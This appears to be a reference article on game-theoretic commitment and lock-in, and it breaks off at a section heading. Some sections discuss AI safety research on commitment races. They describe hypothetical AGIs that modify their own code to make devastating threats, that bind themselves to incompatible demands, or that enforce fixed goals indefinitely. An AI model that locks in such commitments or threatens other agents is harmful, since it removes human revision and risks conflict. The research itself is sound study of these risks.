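# Binding early commitments by actors with advanced AI, and the loss of later revision

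## What a binding commitment is and why it can pay

A binding commitment is a step by which a person, company, state or AI system gives up the ability to choose differently later. The step may remove an option altogether, as when an army burns the bridge behind it, or it may leave the option available but make using it so damaging that nobody expects the committed party to do so. Giving up options is usually a loss, but in bargaining and conflict it can be a gain because it changes what the other side finds worth trying. Researchers studying advanced AI have taken up the idea because AI systems might carry out commitments that no human institution could guarantee, and because some of the choices that states or companies could then make binding would affect everyone who lives later.

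The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its standard form. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he stated it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and that he then saw it confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

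His best-known illustration is the sale of a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but claiming that this is his limit achieves little, since the seller knows he would still gain by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. The buyer has not deceived anyone, because the bet has made his previously false claim true.

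### Commitments, threats and promises

A commitment, broadly defined, is any step that makes a later choice impossible or worse for the one who takes it. It is binding, or irrevocable, when its maker cannot undo it, or can undo it only by losing more than any likely gain. Commitments vary in how firmly they bind. If a buyer who values a house at $20,000 pledges to forfeit $3,000 should he pay more than a stated limit, he would still come out ahead at any price below $17,000, and the seller could hold out for nearly that much. A penalty too small to change the buyer's decision only adds to his losses. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) therefore treats a firm commitment as a penalty large enough that its maker would rather comply in every case.

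A commitment is credible when the other side believes it because its maker will carry it out. People also believe a successful bluff, but the bluffer would not follow through, so the bluff fails as soon as somebody tests it.

Many commitments are conditional on what others do or commit to. In Schelling's usage, a threat is a commitment to respond to some act in a way that one would prefer to avoid once the act has happened. Telling a trespasser that one will shoot is a threat, whereas telling him that one will call the police is only a warning, because one would want to call them anyway. A threat that works never has to be carried out, but if it fails, whoever is bound by it must do something that hurts both sides and no longer serves any purpose.

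A promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and that party can release the promiser from it. A threat would be useless if its target could do the same. Being unable to promise can be as damaging as being unable to threaten. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly keep silent afterwards, but neither of them can find a way to guarantee it. Schelling likewise counts the "right" to be sued among a company's assets, because few people would lend to a company they could not take to court.

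### Two reasons to bind oneself

Schelling's house buyer binds himself to influence someone else. People also bind themselves because they distrust what they will want later. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrates this motive with Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would draw him to his death, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), Elster writes that people bind themselves to guard against passion, changes of preference and inconsistency over time. They do it by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, or keeping themselves from finding out that they exist. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), he distinguishes strategic precommitment, which is aimed at a rival, from nonstrategic precommitment, which is aimed at oneself.

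Losing freedom is a drawback of a commitment aimed at a rival, and the house buyer would happily have it back after the sale. Losing it is the purpose of a commitment aimed at one's later self, but it is hard to say why the earlier self should prevail. Schelling (1980) remembers resolving as a boy, after a film about an Antarctic expedition, to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made that decision every evening while warm, regretted it every night when cold, and made it again the next evening. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) describes a similar puzzle he gives graduate students, which is how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

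Verbeek (2007) uses two cases to give a partial answer in *Rational Self-Commitment*. In the first, Ulysses is an office worker who must pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home to dinner. He expects to prefer the bar when his friends call out to him, and he has grounds for thinking his judgment will be less reliable then than it is now, so he does well to settle the matter in advance. In the second, Mark is eleven and finds girls repulsive, but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. He would be foolish to bind himself to a chaste life, because the change he foresees is a change in what is good for him. A foreseen change of mind therefore justifies binding oneself only if there is some reason to think the later judgment will be worse.

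Self-binding also tends to bind other people. Elster once regarded it as the essence of constitution-making, but he retreated from that view in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), pointing out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. A government that makes a law unalterable mostly binds its successors, who did not agree to it.

### The division game

A simple game shows the strategic motive precisely. Two sides, A and B, have 100 units to divide and get nothing unless they agree. If both stay flexible, each gets 50. Either side can instead bind itself to accept no less than 80. Each cell below lists A's share first.

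| | B flexible | B bound to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A flexible** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A bound to 80** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A can bind itself first to accept no less than 80 units, and B sees it do so. B can then only take the remaining 20 or get nothing, and it takes the 20. A can foresee this, so it binds itself and receives 80 instead of 50. The extra 30 units come entirely out of B's share, and the commitment adds nothing to the total. Promises differ because they can make possible a bargain from which both sides gain.

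Schelling describes the power to commit in such a game as equivalent to having the first move. The committed side leaves the other with what he calls, borrowing from accident law, the "last clear chance" to prevent disaster. The division game shares this structure with Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. In Schelling's own example, a driver speeds up until he cannot stop. The New Statesman, discussing Chicken as a metaphor for nuclear confrontation, mentions a more theatrical tactic in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can still prevent a crash.

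### What the gain depends on

A gets its 80 units only if A cannot undo the commitment, B learns of it in time, B responds to incentives, and B has not already bound itself.

A commitment can be easier to undo than it looks. If B refuses 20 and insists on half, A must choose between getting nothing and getting 50 minus the penalty it set itself, so the commitment holds only if the penalty is above 50. Even a large penalty may fail if the person who would collect it can be paid to waive it. In the house sale, the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third person with nothing. The third person would then do better to accept. Schelling's remedy is to bet with many people, or with someone too costly to reach. Real negotiators use rougher methods. Union leaders stir up their members until accepting a lower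 wage would cost the leaders their posts, and American diplomats can point to a law that Congress will not reconvene in time to change. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves, and that most of the available ways are ambiguous or unsure.

The calculation assumes that B prefers 20 to nothing and acts on that preference. But an angry house seller may reject the offer out of spite, and Schelling notes that fanatics, martyrs and small children are often immune to threats. If B gives way with probability *p*, binding brings A 80*p* on average, compared with a safe 50, so it pays only when *p* is above 62.5 percent. B therefore has a motive to seem unreasonable, and so does A. In *On Escalation* (1965), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". A Hudson Institute collection reprints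 the passage.

If B is already bound, A gets nothing by binding itself and 20 by staying flexible, so committing first is also a defence. In Schelling's example, a police officer writes the car's number on a numbered ticket, which nobody can erase, before speaking to the driver. Any threat from the driver then comes too late. When neither side can see what the other has done, both may bind themselves at once and get nothing.

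#### When the rival sees the commitment imperfectly

A commitment that B does not know about cannot influence B. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if the country is attacked, and plans to announce it a few days later, but an attack begins first. Schelling saw that a side that cannot receive messages therefore has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment cannot deter it from making its own.

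B usually has good but imperfect evidence. Earlier models had assumed that one side moves first and that the other observes the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first assumption but relaxed the second, and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

The division game shows how this can happen once binding has a cost. Suppose A demands 80 in every case and must pay 1 unit to bind itself to the demand. If A doesn't pay, it is bluffing and will settle for 50 if B holds out. B sees a signal, "bound" or "bluffing", that is wrong one time in a hundred. An arrangement in which A always binds itself and B always gives way is not stable. B would be certain that A is bound, so it would dismiss any "bluffing" signal as an error and give way regardless. A could then save its unit by bluffing, and B can work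 this out too. If each side follows a fixed plan (a "pure strategy"), the only stable result is the even split, so a signal that is 99 percent reliable is worthless to A.

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that this conclusion depends on allowing only pure strategies. If the sides may randomize, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone), which is close to the result under perfect observation when the noise is small. In the bluffing version of the division game, A binds itself about 99.3 percent of the time. B gives way whenever the signal reads "bound", and about 97 percent of the time when it reads "bluffing", since most "bluffing" signals are errors. A can then expect 78.97 units, compared with 79 if B saw everything. B has a reason to heed the signal only because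 A occasionally bluffs. The even split remains an equilibrium, but van Damme and Hurkens showed that one theory of how players settle on an equilibrium selects the one that favours the first mover.

Experimental evidence points the same way. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* had people play four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of differing quality, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. Costly observation is a harder problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's action, the payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. This result also depends on the details of the model. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the follower can buy a more or less precise signal, and there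 is a randomized equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. Small errors in B's evidence therefore probably don't destroy A's advantage, but A would still be wise to make the evidence free and hard to ignore.

### Lock-in, reflection and option value

A commitment is an action by an actor, whereas lock-in is a change in which futures remain possible. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They count a feature of the long-term future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and far fewer possibilities have any real probability afterwards. Examples include human extinction and an event after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely to adopt others.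 The philosopher Toby Ord had instead defined lock-in by whether key aspects of civilization are almost impossible to change. His definition requires saying who has the ability to change them, which is awkward if the beings in charge were designed not to want to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also from Forethought, adds that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and other lasting effects of early events.

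Some commitments would end reflection, the process by which people or institutions examine and correct their beliefs and values. MacAskill imagines people who can edit their own minds and who choose to become so certain of a religion that no later evidence could change their minds. Other kinds of stability might protect reflection. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection itself.

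Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It depends on whether one might learn something that would change the choice, and on whether one would still be free to act on it. EPFL's *New Journal Article on the Value of Commitment* describes a three-day game in which a teacher announces on the first day what he will do on the third, and a student hands in some work on the second. The more firmly the teacher has committed himself, the less free he is to base his final action on the quality of the work.

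### The argument about advanced AI

Put together, these ideas yield an argument with five premises:

1. Binding oneself can pay.
2. Advanced AI makes binding easier.
3. It pays to bind early.
4. What actors bind includes matters that reflection would revise.
5. Nobody can undo the results.

If all five are true, then states, companies or AI systems pursuing their own advantage could settle lasting features of the future before anyone has properly examined them.

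The division game supports the premise that a side can benefit from binding itself, but only if the game's four conditions hold and that side has a rival to influence. Schelling noticed that parties lacked a reliable device for binding themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI could make binding easier by providing one. They say parties who disagree could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the power to enforce it.

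An actor that binds itself early secures the first move and forestalls a rival, but it chooses with less knowledge, and if both sides hurry they may make incompatible commitments. Whether they would revise their commitments on reflection depends on what they are bargaining over. They would find little to correct in a demand for 80 units of money, but a great deal in a constitution that AI systems enforce on everyone, which is one of MacAskill's examples.

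The last premise rests on claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with AGI a dominant institution could pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years. They claim only that this would be feasible, and they allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals its founders could not later change. If later generations can reverse earlier commitments, a bad one is a serious mistake that they can repair.

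## Races to commit first

If committing first gains a side 30 extra units, both sides will want to commit first. In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before the other, so all commit sooner than is good for them collectively. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that such races could push advanced AI systems into drastic commitments before they understand them.

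The argument by Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, concerns a narrow kind of agent that he calls a consequentialist. It chooses every action by its expected consequences and gives no weight to how the situation came about, so it makes the best of its remaining options even if somebody has deliberately narrowed them. Kokotajlo calls such an agent a bully because it will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and a coward because it adapts to whatever incentives others have set up. In the division game, it demands 80 from a flexible rival and accepts 20 from a bound one.

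Reputation usually restrains both tendencies. Even a consequentialist child will refuse to hand over his lunch money if paying once invites more bullying. But reputation stops being a restraint when the stakes are high enough or when it matters little enough. Whichever of two consequentialists commits first can then largely control what the other does, and since both can foresee this, they have a reason to commit quickly.

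An agent that hurries to commit gives up the chance to learn more about the world, about bargaining and about its rival. Both agents would do better if both waited, but each does better by committing slightly before the other. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. He expects consequentialists to stop thinking too soon, even though they will weigh the value of further thought. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. This would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

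### What "first" means

Who commits "first" here depends on which commitments each agent knew about when it made its own, not on the date. Suppose A binds itself in January to demand 80, and B does the same in March without having heard of A. A's two-month lead gives it no advantage, and when they meet they both get nothing. Suppose instead that A has studied B closely enough to be sure that B will bind itself to demand 80 in March whatever A does. A consequentialist A will then settle for 20 in January, so B has effectively moved first even though it acts later.

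Ignorance can therefore be an advantage, as it is for Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive messages. A may decide not to look at what B is doing, but that decision is also a commitment and carries the usual risk. If both drivers in a game of Chicken know that they are both blindfolded, neither gains by throwing out the steering wheel, but if each wrongly believes that the other can see, both may throw theirs out.

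Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit first is greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents that may never communicate act on predictions of each other's reasoning. Agents can't bluff in that setting, and one that keeps thinking risks discovering a rival's commitment and submitting to it. It may be tempted to become "updateless", which means following the policy that looked best before it learned its situation. This amounts to making many commitments at once.

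### What a race costs

Suppose A and B decide at the same moment whether to try to bind themselves to 80. Each attempt sticks with probability *q*, independently of the other, and a side whose attempt fails remains flexible. If both try, A faces four possible outcomes:

- Only A's attempt sticks, with probability *q*(1−*q*), and A gets 80.
- Only B's attempt sticks, with probability *q*(1−*q*), and A gets 20.
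- Neither attempt sticks, with probability (1−*q*)², and A gets 50.
- Both attempts stick, with probability *q*², and A gets nothing.

These average 50(1−*q*²) for each side. If only one side tries, it expects 50 + 30*q* and the other expects 50 − 30*q*.

If B refrains, A does better by trying. If B tries, A expects 50(1−*q*²) from trying and 50 − 30*q* from refraining, so trying is better whenever *q* is below 0.6. Below that threshold, each side does better by trying, regardless of what the other does. At *q* = 0.5, the expected payoffs, with A's first, are as follows.

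| | B refrains | B tries |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 50, 50 | 35, 65 |
| **A tries** | 65, 35 | 37.5, 37.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides try to commit, and each expects 37.5 units when it could have had 50, because one time in four both attempts succeed and all 100 units are lost.

When *q* is above 0.6, the game becomes Chicken, and trying is worthwhile only if the other side is likely enough to refrain. An outcome where one side tries and the other holds back is stable, but nothing in the game determines which side tries. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side tries with probability 0.6/*q*, so each ends up bound 60 percent of the time. A bound side then expects 0.4 × 80 = 32, and a flexible side expects 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32, so neither gains by changing its plan. Both are bound 36 percent of the time. More reliable devices do not help, because the sides try less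 often and both end up bound just as often. They would do better only if something settled which side goes first, but each is racing to be that side.

The threshold is 0.6 because the side that gives way still gets 20. If a bound side demanded all 100 units, its rival would lose nothing by being bound as well, so trying would be the better choice at any *q* between 0 and 1. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) lets the two sides choose their own demands. In its model, when attempts require few resources but may fail, both sides try to claim everything, and conflict occurs with probability *q*². When attempts never fail, there are three possible outcomes: two in which one side takes the whole surplus, and one with a high probability of conflict.

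*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) was the first formal treatment of the problem. In its model, two sides announce demands without knowing how much they would lose by backing down. Each then learns its own potential loss, but not its rival's, and decides whether to hold firm. Conflict can occur, and if large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of it. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) studies a close variant and finds a threshold of one half, below which some risk of conflict is unavoidable, for each side's chance of facing a loss so large that it cannot back down. Weak commitments make conflict harder to rule out because each side is gambling that its own attempt to commit will hold and the other's will fail, and the gamble looks best when attempts often fail.

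Weak commitments also do little damage. At *q* = 0.1, if both sides try to commit, each still expects 49.5. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* similarly shows that as both sides' ability to commit shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that wastes nothing.

#### When greed backfires

Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that a side's chance of committing successfully doesn't depend on how much it demands. Dutta drops this assumption. In his main model, the sides learn almost exactly what retreat would cost each of them before deciding whether to retreat. A greedy demand can then backfire. If A demands 95 out of 100, B has only 5 to gain by conceding, so even a modest cost of backing down is enough to keep B firm. When both sides face the same uncertain cost that could fall anywhere in a wide range, the side with the smaller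 demand tends to prevail, so each side wants to be the more moderate one and conflict disappears. Conflict also disappears when the two sides' costs are independent, provided high costs are likely enough.

Dutta's example is the Indian activist Anna Hazare, whose movement and the Indian government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill. At first, nobody knew which side the public would favour. Hazare attracted so much support that retreating would have ruined his credibility, while the government had less to lose. Polls and rallies made this clear to everyone, and the government backed down.

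The two models disagree because Dutta's negotiators can still make a choice after seeing each other's demands. The government in his example could retreat and accept the political damage. A system that cannot revise its demand has no such choice, so Ellingsen and Miettinen's pessimistic model is the better guide to fully binding commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group focused on conflict between powerful AI systems, is worried about this danger. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests that AIs might commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. This could allow new kinds of cooperation, but it could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

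Commitments that wear off cause a different kind of loss, which is delay. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, commitments lapse at random and negotiators can make new ones, so incompatible demands lead to a war of attrition. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that if a deal needs unanimous consent, there is always an equilibrium in which some value is lost. Efficient equilibria also exist, but only if commitments are likely enough to hold and there are few enough parties. Under any majority or supermajority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can go ahead without a stubborn party. A treaty that every AI power must sign is therefore more exposed to this problem than one that most of them can bring into force.

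### When two ideas of fairness collide

People in laboratory experiments have been much less greedy than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 participants divide 12 euros in pairs over 16 rounds, changing partners each round. One member of each pair proposed a division, and the other could accept or refuse. A refusal left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In some sessions, responders could first commit to a minimum share, which the computer enforced. A purely self-interested responder should have demanded 10 euros. Nobody did, and the average commitment was about 6.4 euros.

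When proposers could commit at the same time, responders clustered even more tightly around the equal split. In the late rounds, almost every pair that could use commitments reached agreement, while pairs playing the ordinary game without them still failed fairly often. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern. The experiment does not directly test the calculation with *q*, because its commitments always held. It does show that the power to commit need not lead to extreme demands, at least where stakes are small and there is an obvious fair division.

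Agreement is harder when there is more than one such division. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes experiments by Alvin Roth and collaborators in which two people bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each person's share of the tickets was their percentage chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one and $20 for the other. When each knew only their own prize, almost all pairs split the tickets equally. When both knew both prizes, the person with the $5 prize often asked for more than half. That person would have needed 80 tickets to equalize expected winnings, and agreements averaged about halfway between that division and an equal split of the tickets. Between 8 and 33 percent of pairs failed to agree, depending on the conditions. Pairs failed most often when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

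Kokotajlo's example of a disaster has the same structure. Two AGIs think about bargaining, and each modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they are locked into war.

The Nash solution chooses the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. If both sides value every unit equally, both rules give an even split, but they can differ when the sides value units differently. Suppose A receives a share *x* of the whole and B receives the remaining 1−*x*. A's utility is *x*. B's is √(1−*x*), so B values its first units most and gets half its maximum utility from a quarter of the whole.

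Nash's rule maximizes *x*√(1−*x*), which gives *x* = 2/3, so A gets 0.667 and B gets 0.333. Each side's highest possible utility is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets *x* = √(1−*x*), which gives A 0.618 and B 0.382. If A sincerely believes in Nash's rule and B in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A claims 0.667 and B claims 0.382. These claims add up to 1.049, which exceeds the total available by less than a twentieth. If both sides have bound themselves to their claims, they both get nothing.

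If A and B had each held the other's standard, their claims would have added up to about 0.951 and they could easily have agreed. A collision requires each side to hold the standard that favours it. We should expect that combination if agents have any tendency to find self-serving arguments convincing.

### Would capable agents race at all?

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment by altering its code, that victims might find some AIs harder to retaliate against, and that reputation might restrain AIs less. Brutal threats also occur among humans, especially where no authority can stop them. Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other bad arguments for haste, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo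 hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

#### Refusing to reward the first mover

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, has a more fundamental objection. He argues that commitment races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet a committed rival. Suppose he is dividing $10 with someone who insists on $6, and he considers $5 fair. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other person would expect a little less than $5 and gain nothing by insisting. Committing earlier wouldn't help the other person, because Yudkowsky's response would be the same.

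In the division game, B would accept A's demand for 80 about 62 percent of the time, just under the 62.5 percent above which A gains by binding itself. If A knows this, it has no reason to bind itself. But if A is already bound, B expects only 12.4 units from this policy, compared with 20 from giving in. B keeps to the policy anyway because always giving in would make such demands profitable.

Kokotajlo largely agrees. An agent that follows this policy is not a consequentialist in his narrow sense, and he expects agents worth calling rational to handle these situations gracefully. He is less sure that the AIs people build will be like that. On the standard account, a rational agent chooses the best response to its situation, and this works well in most settings. Developers may deliberately build AIs to choose this way, or an AI may learn to do so early and enter a race before it can learn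 anything better.

A deeper difficulty is that the policy assumes A will adapt to B, since it works by changing what A finds profitable. But A can likewise adopt a rule of punishing anyone who holds out for 50, assuming that B will adapt to A. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently capable agents would refuse to play this game and leave the other side with nothing to gain from it. That may be right, but it requires capable agents to converge on similar ideas of when to refuse, and nobody has shown that they would. An A that expects most others to give way might still bind itself, and its mistake would then hurt both sides.

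One clear advantage of the policy over an unconditional refusal is that small disagreements cause small losses. In the example with two fairness standards, B thinks A deserves 0.618, but A demands 0.667. B would accept just under 93 percent of the time, so the two sides would fight about 7 percent of the time instead of always.

#### Leaving the problem to a superintelligence

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues more optimistically that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, will find a solution by itself. It imagines two superintelligences that learn of each other's commitments by simulating each other. According to the post, they are under no real time pressure, because each can think for as long as it likes and need only finish its commitment before it simulates the other. Each knows that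 the other is doing the same, so both have a reason to choose compatible demands, such as roughly half each.

The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if they misjudge slightly. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which it falls short of its own 51. Both end up with 47 percent. Without the extra punishment, a side could demand 70 percent at no risk, hoping to meet someone who asks for only 30.

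Under these rules, the total loss is three times the overlap between the demands. Demands based on the two fairness standards overlap by 4.9 percentage points, so the sides would lose about 15 percent of the pie instead of all of it. If both demanded 80 percent, they would still lose everything. The scheme reduces the loss when sincere demands are slightly incompatible, but it does not make extreme demands compatible.

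Within days the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the main argument. Suppose B has committed to an equal split but is considering an exception, under which it would give way to any rival that turned itself into a "rock with an ultimatum" before it could know about the exception. B seems to lose nothing by making this exception. The exception can't encourage anyone to become a rock, since it excludes everyone who was influenced by it, and it gets B 20 units from the rocks it meets. But if agents in general reason like this, an agent that binds itself to 80 while knowing nothing about the others will do very well, and the race starts again. The author still thinks the graduated punishments could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster, but no longer thinks that delaying the first look is enough to prevent a race.

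Even if a mature superintelligence could solve the problem, it might inherit commitments made before it could. Kokotajlo argues that agents have an incentive to commit early, while they still know little. The people who build early AI systems could also commit those systems too early, for example by training one to hold a rigid standard of fairness without checking what happens when it deals with an agent that holds a different standard.

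#### Deciding from behind a veil of ignorance

Another proposal is that agents should honour the commitments they would have made from behind a veil of ignorance. The philosopher John Rawls used this device to think about justice by imagining people who choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. An agent that did not know whether it was A or B, or what it would value, would not want both sides to bind themselves to 80 and get nothing.

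The veil rules out pure waste more easily than it rules out aggressive demands. An agent with an equal chance of being A or B expects 50 units from an even split, and the same from a split that gives A 80 and B 20. If A values each unit three times as much as B does, the even split is worth 100 on average and the unequal one 130, so an agent behind the veil would prefer to accept A's demand for 80. An agent whose utility grew exponentially with the number of paperclips might claim nearly everything on these grounds. Some would accept that as the best outcome overall, while others would take it as evidence against adding up preferences in this way.

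Agents could also disagree about which veil to use. There may be several natural ways to specify what agents do not know behind it, and several ways to compare their gains. If one version slightly favours A and another slightly favours B, A has a reason to bind itself early to the one that favours it. The proposal can end a race only among agents that already agree on how to compare their gains, or that agree on a method before they know which would suit them.

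## Stubborn values as a bargaining advantage, and selection for them

A stubborn agent is one whose values or character make it hold to a demand even when it would do better to yield. It need not race to bind itself, because anyone who recognises its stubbornness has to treat the demand as fixed. The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), arguing that emotions such as anger and guilt can serve as commitment devices.

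In one of his examples, Smith wants a briefcase worth $200 that belongs to Jones. If Smith steals it, Jones can take him to court, but that would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Jones only weighs costs, he will let the matter go, and Smith can steal the briefcase without risk if he knows this. But if Smith knows that Jones flies into a rage when cheated and would go to court whatever it cost, he leaves the briefcase alone, so Jones's temper protects his property without his having to sue.

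If Jones were bluffing, he would back down once the briefcase was gone. A bet like the one Schelling's house buyer makes would cover only the theft Jones had foreseen, and whoever held the bet could release him from it. Real anger covers cases he never thought about, and nobody can waive it, including Jones. That is also a drawback, because if Smith misjudges him and takes the briefcase, Jones will spend $300 over a $200 briefcase, and he'll do the same with the next thief.

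Anger deters Smith only if he can tell that it is real. Frank pointed to signs that most people find hard to fake, such as blushing and some facial expressions, but he did not expect them to expose every pretender. He argued that when nearly everyone is honest, checking a stranger's character is wasted effort, so people stop checking, and cheats prosper until checking is worthwhile again. By the same reasoning, some people will always fake a temper.

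### Imitating the stubborn

Imitated stubbornness can dominate bargaining even when real stubbornness is rare. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two sides that can make offers very frequently. Each side is probably flexible, but has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. Neither side knows which kind it faces.

A flexible side that offers a compromise reveals that it is flexible. Its rival might still be stubborn and can keep posing as such, so the exposed side soon gives in. The economist Roger Myerson had already shown that if only one side might be stubborn, that side gets its full demand almost at once, however small the chance that it really is stubborn. Each flexible side's only real options are therefore to keep posing as stubborn or to concede everything the other demands. This makes the bargaining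 a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes the other will give up first. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, contrasts this with earlier models, where the outcome depended heavily on who made the offers and how much time passed between them.

Let *i* and *j* stand for the two sides, and suppose that *i* is flexible and wonders whether to hold out a moment longer. If it concedes now, it gets whatever *j*'s demand leaves over. Waiting makes that remainder less valuable, but *j* may concede in the meantime, and then *i* gets its own full demand. For *i* to be willing either to wait or to concede, the cost and the expected gain must balance. They do so when *j* concedes at the rate

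λ_j = r_i(1 − α_j) / (α_i + α_j − 1)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- λ_j is the chance per unit of time that *j* concedes, given that it has not done so yet.
- r_i is *i*'s impatience, the rate at which a delayed deal loses value for *i*.
- α_i and α_j are the shares that the two sides demand, which together exceed the whole.
- 1 − α_j is what *i* gets by conceding, and α_i + α_j − 1 is how much more it gets if *j* concedes instead.

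Suppose both sides in the division game demand 80 units, and each day of delay reduces a deal's value by 3 percent. Each side concedes at a rate of 0.03 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 1 percent a day. Only flexible sides concede, so each day a side holds out makes it more likely that it is truly stubborn. If each side had a 1 percent chance of being stubborn at the start, both are certain that the other is stubborn after about 460 days without a concession. The talks fail for good only if both really are stubborn, which happens one time in 10,000, so the damage comes from the delay. A flexible side expects only 20 units, the same as if it had conceded immediately, and more than 60 of the 100 units are lost.

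#### Who gains

The advantage goes to the side that could prove its stubbornness sooner. If z_i is the initial chance that *i* is stubborn, proving it takes time T_i = −ln(z_i)/λ_i. Both sides must become certain of each other's stubbornness at the same moment. Otherwise the slower side, if flexible, would give in as soon as it was sure its rival was stubborn, and the rival would stop conceding shortly before then to collect the prize. The slower side must therefore concede at the very start with enough probability to make the two times equal.

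The table below applies this to the division game. Unless the first column gives a different value, both sides demand 80, have a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, and lose 3 percent a day.

| Situation | A expects, if flexible | B expects, if flexible |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides are alike | 20 | 20 |
| A has a 10 percent chance of being stubborn | 74 | 20 |
| A loses only 1.5 percent a day | 74 | 20 |
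| A demands only 60 | 56 | 40 |

In all but the first situation, B concedes at once nine times in ten. A reputation for possible stubbornness is therefore worth 54 units to a flexible A, even though A is still probably bluffing. Moderation also helps, because a rival with more to gain by conceding is easier to persuade. Dutta's negotiators benefit from modest demands for a similar reason.

Abreu and Gul also found that the waste disappears if flexible sides can imitate many different stubborn demands and real stubbornness becomes vanishingly rare on both sides at a similar rate. The flexible sides then choose demands that are almost compatible and agree quickly. The more patient side gets more, and equally patient sides split evenly. The losses in the first row are heavy because 80 is the only stubborn demand available to imitate.

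People do imitate stubborn bargainers when they get the chance. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran the model in a laboratory with some players whose demands were fixed in advance. The other participants imitated these players, broadly as the theory predicts.

### When stubbornness spreads

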